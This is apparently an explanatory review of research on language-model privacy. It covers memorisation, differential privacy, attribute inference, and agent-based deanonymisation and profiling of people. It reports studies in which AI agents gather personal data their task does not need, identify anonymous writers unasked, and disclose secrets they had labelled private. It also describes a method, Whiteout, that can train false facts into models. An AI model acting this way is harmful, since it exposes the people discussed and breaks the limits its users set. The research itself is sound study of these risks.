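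Some evidence points the other way. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned texts into multiple-choice questions and inferred membership from the model's answers. It reports an average AUC of 0.873 across six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But OpenAI hasn't published the training data for those two, so outsiders can't be sure which texts were in it. A model may also answer correctly because it learned the content from another text. For example, it could correctly answer that Mara is a school nurse because it trained on a newspaper article about her vaccination campaign, even if the staff list was never in its training data.

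Even a valid score of that size would be little help in identifying individual training texts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 school staff lists were in the training data, and a method catches 8 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its AUC would be about 0.88, but it would wrongly flag around 500 lists, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

A poor average score doesn't show that a model hasn't memorised personal data, either. Baidoo and Diboo warn that the average difference between training texts and other texts can be tiny even when a few rare texts stand out sharply. Those few may be the ones that matter. Brown and colleagues note that models are especially likely to memorise unusual text, which is more likely to be private.

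### What differential privacy promises

Extraction and membership inference look for leaks in a finished model. Differential privacy limits them during training, typically by adding random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. Because of the noise, the same data can produce many different models, each with some probability. The definition compares those probabilities. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

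Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. Brown and colleagues use the simpler version, in which δ = 0.

Let S be the set of all models that would give out Mara's phone number. Suppose training without her record has a one in a million chance of producing such a model by luck. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding her record can multiply that chance by at most e, raising it to no more than about 2.7 in a million. The guarantee holds whatever her record contains and whatever prompt the banned man tries. The developer doesn't need to know that the record contains a phone number.

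Suppose instead that colleagues copied her number into ten emails, so it appears in ten records. Removing one email can change the chance by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7, so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. The chance could then be as high as 22,000 in a million, or 2.2%. With fourteen emails, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

The number may still not leak, because the bound is a worst case, and Brown and colleagues note that real leakage is usually lower. But people choose differential privacy for its guarantee, which weakens exponentially as a secret spreads.

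Brown and colleagues' example of Alice, who tells her friends Bob and Charlie about her divorce, shows why this matters for ordinary conversation. How well the guarantee protects her depends on what counts as a record:

- If a record is a single message, and the friends exchange ten messages about the divorce, the factor is again about 22,000.
- If a record is everything one person has written, and all three friends mention it, the factor is e^3, or about 20.
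- If Alice also tells a support group and ten people end up writing about it, the factor is back to about 22,000.

The divorce is just as private in the third case as in the second. For the 300 reporters who worked on the Panama Papers before publication, the factor would have 131 digits.

The guarantee limits what a model reveals because of a given record, so it is also not a guarantee to the person a secret is about. If Mara never wrote anything online but ten colleagues discussed her scan, a guarantee covering her own writing gives her no protection, because there is none of her writing to remove.

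The noise also makes models less accurate and training more expensive. Google has trained a research model called VaultGemma with differential privacy, but Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, think makers of mainstream models are unlikely to do the same soon.

Comparing results with and without a piece of data can also show where a disclosure came from. Suppose an assistant has access to an email that contains Mara's address, and it gives the address to a user. A tester who compared the answer with the email would conclude that the address came from there. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) suggests removing the address from the email and asking again. If the assistant still gives the address, the model must have learned it in training.

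They measure this by taking the natural logarithm of the answer's probability with the email and without it, then finding the difference. If the address has a probability of 90% with the email and 3% without it, the difference is about 3.4, and the email accounts for most of that probability. If the probability is 90% both times, the difference is zero. The method needs the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold for commercial products.

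### Should models train only on text meant for the public?

Brown and colleagues use the weaknesses of these protections to argue for a much stricter rule about training data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information in the right settings and to the right people.
2. Removing private text before training would achieve this only if developers could specify what is private and recognise it wherever it appears. In ordinary writing, they can't.
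3. Differential privacy would achieve it only if secrets had clear borders, so that each one fitted inside a record. In ordinary writing, they don't.
4. Asking people for consent doesn't fill the gap, because other people also write about their secrets.
5. Developers should therefore train models only on text that was explicitly intended for the public.

There are strong reasons to doubt that removing personal data from training text works. A filter can miss even details with a standard format if somebody writes the digits as words, or gives an email address as "first initial last name at gmail dot com". A message asking Alice who will have custody of the children reveals her divorce without mentioning it. Deleting duplicates doesn't help much either, because ten friends will describe the same divorce differently. What counts as sensitive can also change after the filter has run.

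Even secrets that are easy to recognise appear in the raw web data used for training. Mireshghallah and Li cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one archive from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers use for training. Developers may filter such an archive first, but those who rely on removal have many secrets to catch.

Brown and colleagues accept that imperfect protection is better than none. A filter that catches most phone numbers does some good, and so does differential privacy for someone whose secret appears in only one record. But they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving", because the phrase suggests that people can stop worrying.

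The proposed solution is harder to defend than the criticism. Deciding whether a text was meant for the public requires knowing its context, which is also why private text is hard to recognise, and Brown and colleagues concede that separating out text meant for the public remains difficult. The rule also has to specify whose intention counts. When the banned man posts Mara's mobile number on a website, he intends the public to read it, so the rule excludes his post only if it depends on Mara's wishes, which aren't in the post.

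The rule would still exclude some clear cases, such as the emails of the Enron staff whose addresses GPT-J-6B reproduced. They were writing to one another at work and had no idea that their emails would become public. The rule would also exclude social media posts made public by accident. It is uncertain how much performance would suffer, but Brown and colleagues themselves stress that language models improve with more data. They suggest making up some of the loss by training a model further on a user's private text, provided that only that user can access the model.

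Mireshghallah and Li make a different objection, that this line of research gets too much attention. Mireshghallah also co-wrote the earlier paper with Brown, so this is partly a change of emphasis. The two researchers call word-for-word reproduction of training data "overrated" as a threat, particularly for text that appears fewer than four times. Developers train on huge, varied collections and go through them only a few times, so the model has little opportunity to memorise any one page. On this view, Mara's entry in a single staff list is probably safe.

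They make an exception for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of documents. The model may process the same documents many times. Mireshghallah and Li cite research in which fine-tuning raised memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%. If Mara's school fine-tuned a model on its own emails to help staff write letters, her details would be at much greater risk than they were on the web.

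Of the privacy papers they sorted, only 5.8% were about inferring people's attributes from clues, 2% were about leaks from a conversation or from connected tools, and 0.2%, or about three papers, were about gathering scattered public facts. They think research is missing in these three areas. But their largest category, leakage of training data, is broad enough to include work on differential privacy, making models forget things, and stealing models. A count of papers also can't show that researchers have their priorities wrong without a measure of how much harm each problem causes, and nobody has one.

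Mara's case still supports them, since an assistant that can search the web can find her address whether or not any model has memorised it. Neither training only on text meant for the public nor differential privacy would change that. But the claim that memorisation of web text is a minor threat is based largely on attacks that failed or were weak, and Cooper and colleagues' results show that a model can memorise much more than a realistic attack extracts. Brown and colleagues add that attacks only get better.

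### Consistent answers and correct ones

Ha and colleagues are more worried about memorisation. They asked Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including technology executives, athletes and federal judges. They told the model not to search the internet, so that the answers would come from training. It gave a precise birthday 100% of the time, a "consistent" email address 58% of the time and a "consistent" home address 54% of the time. Ha and colleagues call all three figures regurgitation rates and say the results confirm a real risk of leakage.

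The birthdays are believable, since famous people's birthdays are all over the web. For a later experiment with 21 public figures, Ha and colleagues checked each birthday against Wikipedia. But birthdays on Wikipedia are already public, and the result is little evidence about a school nurse whose birthday may appear online once or not at all.

For the email and home addresses, they don't report checking whether the answers were correct. A model can give the same wrong answer consistently. It might repeat a company's general contact address, a house that a judge sold years ago, or a street where a rich actor might plausibly live. The prompts also asked for detailed answers, which discourages a model from saying it doesn't know.

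A model can give consistent answers that are false. Whiteout, the tool the paper introduces, protects a person by training the model on a made-up replacement for the real detail. Afterwards, more than 80% of the model's answers matched the made-up detail exactly. Anyone who judged those answers by their consistency would wrongly conclude that the model was leaking private data.

The 58% and 54% figures therefore show that Llama 3.2 gives a stable answer for many well-known names, but not how many real addresses it disclosed. The true disclosure rate could be as low as zero, or higher than those figures if some of the less consistent answers were correct.

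A useful matched comparison would have been to ask the model for the home addresses of people who don't exist. If it gave consistent addresses for half of them too, the 54% figure for real people would not be evidence of memorisation. Checking the answers directly would be more conclusive, but somebody would have to collect the home addresses of federal judges, which creates another privacy risk.

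For their main experiments, Ha and colleagues trained invented email and home addresses into the models and then tested whether Whiteout could hide them. Because they had planted the addresses themselves, they could score the answers with confidence without looking anyone up. Ten examples of the replacement were usually enough. None of the seven models tested gave out the protected detail afterwards, even under several kinds of attack. However, an address that a model has just learned from 25 training examples may behave differently from one that it saw once on the web.

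Whiteout could be misused, because the same method can replace true facts with false ones. Ha and colleagues used five examples to get models to give a wrong address for the White House. A more immediate limitation for someone like Mara is that the design assumes the protected detail has already been removed from the internet and from public records. Her address is still in the property register, so an assistant with web search could copy the real address from there instead of giving the made-up one in the model.

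## Inferring facts and identifying people from scattered clues

Suppose that the property register no longer shows Mara's address and that no model has memorised her phone number. The man she banned could still learn a good deal about her from text that contains no secret. He could do so in three ways:

- Attribute inference means working out an unstated fact about a person from clues in text. Mara grumbles on the forum that the swing bridge made her late again, and a model concludes that she lives in one of the few towns that have one.
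- Aggregation means joining facts that are harmless separately but reveal something together. The school website gives Mara's working hours, and a running club lists her in its results every Saturday. Anyone who knows her address can now tell when her house is likely to be empty.
- Re-identification means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text to a named person. A model reads the moderator's posts and answers that the writer is Mara Lind.

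The defences differ too. Taking down the running club's results would make it harder to tell when her house is empty, but would do nothing about the bridge.

### Working out what a writer left unsaid

Research on attribute inference with large language models began with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). In its best-known example, someone complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly places the writer in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

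Researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled them for eight attributes, including location, age, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was highest for sex, at 97.8%, and lowest for income, at 62.5%. They estimated that using the model cost 1/100 as much as using human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

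These figures measure how often the model agreed with labels that Staab and colleagues wrote after carefully reading the profiles. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were right. If a user only pretended to live in Melbourne, the labeller and the model could both be fooled, and the model's answer would count as correct. Staab and colleagues also left out the roughly 10% of labels they were least sure of. The test can't credit a model for inferring something that no human reader would notice, because no human would have written a label for it.

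Deleting the obvious clues helped only partly. After a commercial tool had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4's accuracy in inferring location fell from 86% to about 55%. Local slang and habits remained in the text.

A more recent study, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), reports accuracy of 76.5% for the first guess and 94.3% for any of three guesses. The three-guess figure overstates a model's ability when a question has few possible answers. On the question of how often a person gets social or emotional support, the first guess was right only 39.6% of the time, but one of three was right 81.1% of the time. If that question had five possible answers, three different random guesses would include the right one 60% of the time.

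People are bad at seeing what their words reveal, so Mara's decision to post about the bridge doesn't mean she accepted the risk. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked which of eight attributes a model could infer. The participants did only a little better than chance. After learning which attribute it was, they tried to rewrite the text to hide it and succeeded 28% of the time. Most of them paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making the text vaguer worked better, as did having ChatGPT rewrite it.

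Models also draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) found that assistants make unsupported claims about their users, and do so more freely when an attribute is hard to observe. Suppose a colleague's assistant infers from Mara's hospital appointment that she is pregnant, and mentions it in an email to the head teacher. The inference is wrong, but it still causes her trouble at work. A benchmark that counts only correct inferences would record this as a failed attack.

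### Joining harmless facts

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent (a model that takes a series of actions by itself, such as searching the web) to see how much an outsider could gather about one person. They recruited 30 computer scientists who agreed to be investigated and gave the agent only each person's name and employer.

The GPT-4o version of the agent refused 30% of the time. When it didn't refuse, it found about 70 facts per person in about five minutes, and 92% of them were correct. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The Gemini 2.5 Pro version found about 96 facts in 21 minutes, and about seven of them were wrong. Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $3 per person. They describe academics as a worst case because so much about them is public, so an agent would probably find less about someone with a less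 public job, such as a school nurse.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people and found that conclusions assembled from several sources felt more invasive than facts inferred from one. Respondents' answers on whether investigating someone's public information violates privacy ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion", so annotators drawn from such a group would give conflicting labels.

People who have been doxxed describe something similar. The survivors interviewed for *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), a study of social media in mainland China, usually traced their exposure to a combination of sources rather than a single disclosure. Location tags on posts narrowed the search without giving an exact place. Old posts did little harm until someone connected them to a newly exposed name or phone number. Similarly, a joke about parents that Mara made on the forum five years ago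 might do little harm until the parents learn that she wrote it.

Aggregation is hard to catch by checking answers one at a time. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines systems of several agents, each of which gives an answer that is harmless by itself. Suppose the school's assistant confirms that the nurse's office closes every third Thursday, and the hospital's assistant confirms that its kidney clinic runs every third Thursday. Neither has disclosed anything about Mara's health, so checking either answer alone would reveal no violation. A parent who asked both might still conclude, perhaps wrongly, that Mara is a patient at the clinic.

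### Naming an anonymous writer

Re-identification is older than language models. In the 2000s, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed they could link supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on IMDb. Their method needed an algorithm built for the task and data arranged in tables.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a version of this with general-purpose agents. They took 1,000 Netflix users and gave the agent two of one user's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered. GPT-5 picked out the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, but did much better with four ratings.

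Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent could identify people from their ordinary, unstructured writing on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They needed to know who the writers were to score the agent's answers, but unmasking anonymous users would have caused the harm they were studying.

So the researchers chose 338 Hacker News users who weren't anonymous, because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each person's posts, then removed names, usernames and personal links from the summary but kept details such as interests and institutions. The agent could search the web and had to identify each person from the summary.

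It correctly identified 226 of the 338, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, and in nearly all the remaining cases it named nobody. Precision was therefore 226 out of 251, or 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues say that these people were easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't hiding, and may discuss past jobs more freely than Mara would. Their posts are just as revealing after the link is removed. Lermen and colleagues therefore expect their recall to be too high for real anonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for those accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more of them on an ordinary profile.

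As with any detector, though, precision falls when correct hits are rarer, so it would be lower for people as careful as Mara.

In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and had their system match the two. Some of the earlier parts had no counterpart. They report that even if only one in 10,000 people had a match, the system would find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

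That figure is much less certain than the others. Among a million people, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To keep its precision at 90%, it could make only one wrong guess about the other 999,900. But the experiment included only about 5,000 people without a match. A system that wrongly named one in every 10,000 such people could easily make no errors on 5,000. Among a million people, it would make about 100 wrong guesses, and its precision would be about 8%.

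Their evidence that people become easier to identify as they write more is stronger. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, the system linked 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, both at 90% precision.

Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on people who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, and the researchers selected 33 who talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people. The researchers checked these matches by hand, rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them, and judged the other nine correct. They say that the true rate is uncertain.

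The 33 were promising subjects because scientists who describe a project have often published a paper about it. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, most of them with people in other kinds of work, and found 43 matches they could verify. That is 3.4%, compared with 27% (nine out of 33) for the scientists. The methods differed, but much of the gap probably comes from who the subjects were.

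### When a model finds a name and withholds it

Nobody could confirm those matches, so Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a test with known answers. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions and had linked to pages about themselves. For each person, a model then wrote an interview they might have given about using AI at work, without stating who they were. Human judges who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Everyone in the sample had sought some publicity, so Wen and Li warn against treating the results as rates for the general population.

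They tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Web search helped all four models tested both with and without it, but three of them still identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. A model can apparently recognise someone from a description without reproducing any passage about them. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models gave it 91% of the time, so the hard part was finding the right page.

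Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews, using 12 of the configurations. They chose interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so average accuracy was high before any defence, at 75.1%. A standard tool that masks the names of people, places and organisations reduced it only to 62.0%, and 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one configuration. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and a length of time. Replacing true details with false ones reduced accuracy to 34.2% but made the interviews untrue.

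Telling the models not to re-identify anyone worked best, cutting average accuracy to 21.6%, but the effect varied widely. Accuracy fell to zero in two configurations, Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half of the people, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose slightly, from 42.7% to 47.6%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the harm to people whom models name wrongly. Despite the instruction, the models named somebody in 727 of 1,716 responses. Only about 370 responses (21.6%) were correct, so roughly half of those that named somebody named the wrong person. If a chatbot tells the banned man that the moderator is Mara's colleague, it puts the colleague at risk instead of Mara.

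In the other 989 responses, the models withheld the name. In 37% of these the model had already retrieved it while searching, and 58% of them still described the person in some detail. A test that checks only whether a response contains the name would pass a model that declined to name Mara but called her "a school nurse who ran last spring's vaccination campaign", which would identify her to everyone in town. It would also pass a model that found her name and returned nothing.

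### Looking up, assembling or telling

Whether the silent model did anything wrong depends on whether the violation is looking up private information, assembling it, or telling somebody.

We can test each answer on a legitimate request. Suppose Mara wants to hire a roofer and asks an assistant to check that he is licensed. The licensing board's website has a page for each roofer, which shows whether the licence is valid and lists any disciplinary findings. This roofer runs his business from home, so the page also gives his home address.

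*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts a violation whenever an agent obtains sensitive personal data that its task doesn't need, even if the agent never mentions the data. An item counts as needed only if the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it. For example, an agent that needs two blood results should request only those, not the patient's entire record with a home address. The study gave ten agents 1,182 routine tasks involving invented records. The agents took too much in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases, and agents that completed more tasks generally took more. For the five agents that also received a privacy instruction, the rate fell but stayed above half its original level.

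By this standard, the assistant needs the roofer's licence status but not his address, and both are on the same page. Every PrivacyPeek task can be completed without taking anything extra, but a web page usually loads all at once. The assistant may even need the address if two roofers have the same name and Mara knows only which street hers lives on, and it can't know that until it opens the page. A rule against looking up personal information would need an exception for what an agent can't avoid seeing, or it would block a check that protects Mara from a bad roofer.

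What an agent looks up still matters, partly because it may later disclose what it collected. When Zhang and colleagues asked a follow-up question after each task, the agents disclosed a protected detail in 16.7% to 57.5% of cases, though in some of those cases they hadn't collected anything extra. Searching can itself disclose information. If an agent types Mara's name and her forum pseudonym into a search engine, the search company receives the link between them, whatever the agent tells the user. But an agent may need to search to learn that it should stay silent. An account that posts about school policy could belong to a senator's office, which signs its posts elsewhere, or to a nurse who has told nobody about it.

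The argument against combining scattered clues is strongest for assistants that remember past conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 cases in which several conversations together reveal a sensitive fact that none of them reveals alone. In a similar case, Mara mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A third contains a directory entry showing that the code belongs to a counselling service. Later she asks the assistant to write a message to a colleague about swapping shifts, and the message says that she will be at counselling.

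With a small open model and six memory systems, the assistants stated the complete sensitive fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model could read the earlier conversations in full. Yang and colleagues then replaced the shared names and labels that connected one record to another, and compared cases in which the service, the place and the date all remained visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. The danger therefore came largely from the connections between details, and a filter that looks for sensitive details would find the same ones before and after the change.

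MemJoin scores only what the assistant writes, so it shows that assembling facts leads to disclosure but does not count assembling them as a violation if the assistant never discloses the result. A ban on assembling facts would go too far, because it would stop the assistant from helping Mara check the roofer. His licence might be only two months old, his previous company might have closed last year, and several customers might have sued it. No single record would worry Mara much, but together they are what she needs to know before paying a deposit. The assistant could join records in the same way to work out where the roofer's children go to school, but that purpose would have nothing to do with the roof.

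Ko and colleagues ran into this problem with the InferLink benchmark. They gave agents two small tables, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person appearing in both, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Nobody asked the agents to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 did so in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Ko and colleagues count these as privacy failures, though some may just be thorough analysis, since matching reviewers to purchases is a natural way to answer that question.

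They also tested requests to find a named customer in the anonymised table, for example to check whether that customer was posting fake reviews. A privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's identification rate from 98% to 3%, but its task-completion score fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's identification rate fell by nearly as much while its task score dropped only five points, so the effect of the instruction on task performance depends a good deal on the model.

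A rule about what the assistant may tell the user handles the roofer's case most easily. The assistant reports that his licence is valid and leaves out his address, and a tester can check this by reading the answer. A model that found Mara's name but didn't reveal it would also pass, which seems right if nobody ever sees the search results.

For the rule to work, though, "telling" has to mean more than printing a name. It should include describing someone well enough for others to recognise them, showing the user the pages the agent found, and sending details to a search engine or another tool. This broader rule covers most of the harm that people fear from looking up and assembling information, because the harm comes when the information reaches someone. It leaves out data that an agent collects unnecessarily and never passes on. Such data creates a risk of exposure but hasn't yet been exposed,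 so it makes sense to measure it separately. Even the broader rule doesn't settle every case, because Mara would have a good reason to ask for the roofer's address if he took her deposit and disappeared.

### The skilled investigator

A sceptic could object that none of this is new, since a good private detective could always have read the moderator's posts, noticed the bridge and the head lice, and found the school nurse. Lermen and colleagues largely agree, writing that their system relies on the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but that the cost has changed.

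The lower cost makes it practical to identify everyone on a forum. If a detective charges $60 an hour and needs three hours per account, identifying all 2,000 members of Mara's forum would cost $360,000, and nobody would pay that to find out who has been complaining about the school. At $1 to $4 per account, it would cost $2,000 to $8,000, which a property developer with a grudge might well pay. Identifying Mara alone would cost at most $4 instead of $180. Anonymity used to protect nearly everyone, because few people were worth three hours of a professional's time. A detective might also ask why a client wants a woman's name and refuse the job. Mireshghallah and Li add that search agents give this ability to people with no technical skill, including stalkers as well as legitimate users.

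Low cost also leads to more mistakes, because it lets people search more accounts. If an agent named the wrong person as often as it did on Hacker News, it would make about 150 false identifications across 2,000 accounts, and a buyer who wanted a list of critics might not check them.

The sceptic is right that, as with public records, the effort of searching does little to stop somebody determined. If the banned man lives in the same town as Mara, he may recognise her from her posts unaided. These studies also measure what agents can do, not how often people use them against one another, so they can't show how many more people have been harmed. Mara benefits from easier searching too. She can check a roofer in a minute, or have an agent examine her own posts to see what they give away, a use Chen and colleagues had in mind for their tool.

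AI companies could try to make it harder again to identify people by having their models refuse such requests. But two of the five most accurate configurations in AgentDoxx used open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect this kind of misuse even on their own services.

A rule based on the sceptic's view could allow a model to reveal anything that an ordinary person could find with modest effort. Labels based on this rule would soon be out of date as models make people easier to identify. On the 143 AgentDoxx interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Part of that difference comes from comparing a small model with a stronger one,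 but an ordinary person can use either.

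## Judging disclosure by its context

A rule about what an assistant may tell people needs a way to decide who may learn what. Most researchers who test language models on this start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory, which Brown and colleagues drew on. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) held that protecting privacy means gathering and passing on information in ways that suit the context and follow its norms of distribution. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary.

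Nissenbaum thinks that every area of life, including public places, has norms about information, so her theory doesn't sort information into public and private. Mara's address is in a property register, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot may give it to the man she banned, who isn't buying the house.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters:

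- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the information type
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent or because the law requires it

People have roles in these flows. Mara is a patient at the hospital and an employee at the school, and different norms apply to her in each place.

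### One diagnosis, seven flows

Suppose Mara's scan shows that she has kidney disease. Each row below changes one parameter of the row above it, except the first row involving the insurer, which starts a new comparison. The verdicts are those most people in a country like Britain would probably give.

| Flow | Parameter changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital sends Mara's diagnosis to her family doctor, in confidence | Starting point | Appropriate |
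| The hospital sends Mara's diagnosis to her head teacher, in confidence | Recipient | Inappropriate |
| Mara tells her head teacher her own diagnosis, in confidence | Sender | Appropriate |
| Mara tells her head teacher her sister's diagnosis, in confidence | Subject | Inappropriate |
| The hospital sends Mara's whole medical record to her health insurer, to settle the bill for her treatment | New starting point | Inappropriate |
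| The hospital sends Mara's diagnosis to her health insurer, to settle the bill for her treatment | Information type | Appropriate |
| The hospital sends Mara's diagnosis to her health insurer, to help it sell her other policies | Transmission principle | Inappropriate |

The sentence "Mara Lind has kidney disease" could appear in six of these flows and would be appropriate in three of them, so an annotator who saw only the sentence couldn't label it as appropriate or inappropriate.

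If a test case states all five parameters, the annotator knows what happened but still has to know the norm. The theory doesn't supply a list of norms. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum says she aims less to stipulate explicit rules than to present the rationale behind them.

Some data is also hard to describe in these terms. Nissenbaum raises the case of bare GPS coordinates, which appear to have no meaning and so seem to fall outside the norms. But a month of coordinates from Mara's phone would show several visits to a kidney clinic.

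### When the norm itself is bad

A norm can be well established and still be unfair. In some places, for example, the norm is for a doctor to tell a husband about his wife's diagnosis. Nissenbaum therefore adds a test of whether a norm, or a new practice that breaks one, is legitimate. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) divides this test into three levels: whose interests the information flow helps or harms, how it affects values such as fairness and democracy, and whether it serves the purposes of the context.

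Suppose the hospital's assistant starts telling the school's assistant whenever a school employee has an illness that may cause absences. This breaks the norm that hospitals don't inform employers, and the test gives fairly clear reasons to keep that norm. The head teacher gains time to arrange cover, but Mara may lose a promotion. The practice is unfair to people with long-term illnesses, who would suffer most of the harm. It also works against the purpose of medicine, because patients who expect their employer to find out may hide their symptoms.

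The test can also allow a disclosure that the patient objects to, so Mara's wishes alone don't determine who may receive her diagnosis. For example, American doctors have to report certain diseases to the authorities. Some patients may find this inappropriate, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, following Nissenbaum, think it fits the public health values of medicine.

This flexibility can make privacy harder to enforce. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a legal critique, argues that the theory's complexity favours well-funded companies over individuals in court. If a company had leaked Mara's diagnosis, its lawyers could argue for months about what the context was and which norms applied. A flat ban on releasing diagnoses would be cruder, but she could enforce it more easily.

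### Turning the theory into tests

ConfAIde, released in 2023, was the first benchmark to test whether language models respect contextual norms, according to its co-author Mireshghallah, in *From Black and White to Gray*. It has four levels of difficulty:

1. The model rates how sensitive a kind of information is, such as a medical diagnosis.
2. It rates short descriptions of someone using information for some purpose.
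3. One person tells another a secret, and the model has to handle a third person who may not know it.
4. The model does a realistic task, such as writing a meeting summary for Alice when the meeting also planned her surprise party.

A good summary for Alice mentions the group lunch but not her surprise party, which models often reminded her to attend. Overall, GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. In 51% of the errors, the model acknowledged that the information was private and then revealed it. In another 38%, it wrongly assumed that the recipient already knew.

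These models are now old, but their errors are still instructive. If a model labelled a secret as private and then revealed it, the model could already recognise the norm, so better definitions of privacy wouldn't have helped it much.

*PrivaCI-Bench* takes its norms from the law. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built it from privacy regulations, real court cases, companies' privacy policies and synthetic examples. They found that models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, identified the sender, recipient and other parameters well but still needed to improve at judging compliance. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes, a label from a court case rests on the authority of the ruling itself. An evaluator can look up the ruling, which is a big advantage over asking annotators for their intuitions.

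But a ruling only settles whether somebody broke the law. The main American health privacy law, for example, applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors. If Mara tells a colleague about her kidney disease and the colleague announces it in the staff room, the colleague hasn't broken that law, although nearly everyone would call the announcement a breach of confidence.

#### CIMemories and the assistant that knows too much

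*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that remember a great deal about their users. It used ten fictional people with an average of 147 attributes each, covering topics such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. The assistant received all of a person's attributes and had about 46 tasks per person, each of which was to write a message on that person's behalf, such as to a landlord about a lease or to a bank about a loan. The same attribute could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.

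This design needs thousands of labels for each person, too many for human annotators, so the researchers had GPT-5 play three types of people from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: one who distrusts organisations with personal data, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who isn't worried. GPT-5 labelled each attribute for each task ten times in each role. The researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed, and left out the rest as ambiguous. On average, each task had about 7 attributes that the model should share, 84 that it should withhold, and 56 (38% of the 147) without a label.

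They scored models in two ways. The violation rate is the share of attributes that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, with five attempts at each task. Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that it included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
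| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The egregious violations included a message that told a landlord the date on which a nurse's licence had been suspended, and another that gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce. Models usually chose the right subject but shared too many details about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial details the office needed and 14.3% of those it didn't need.

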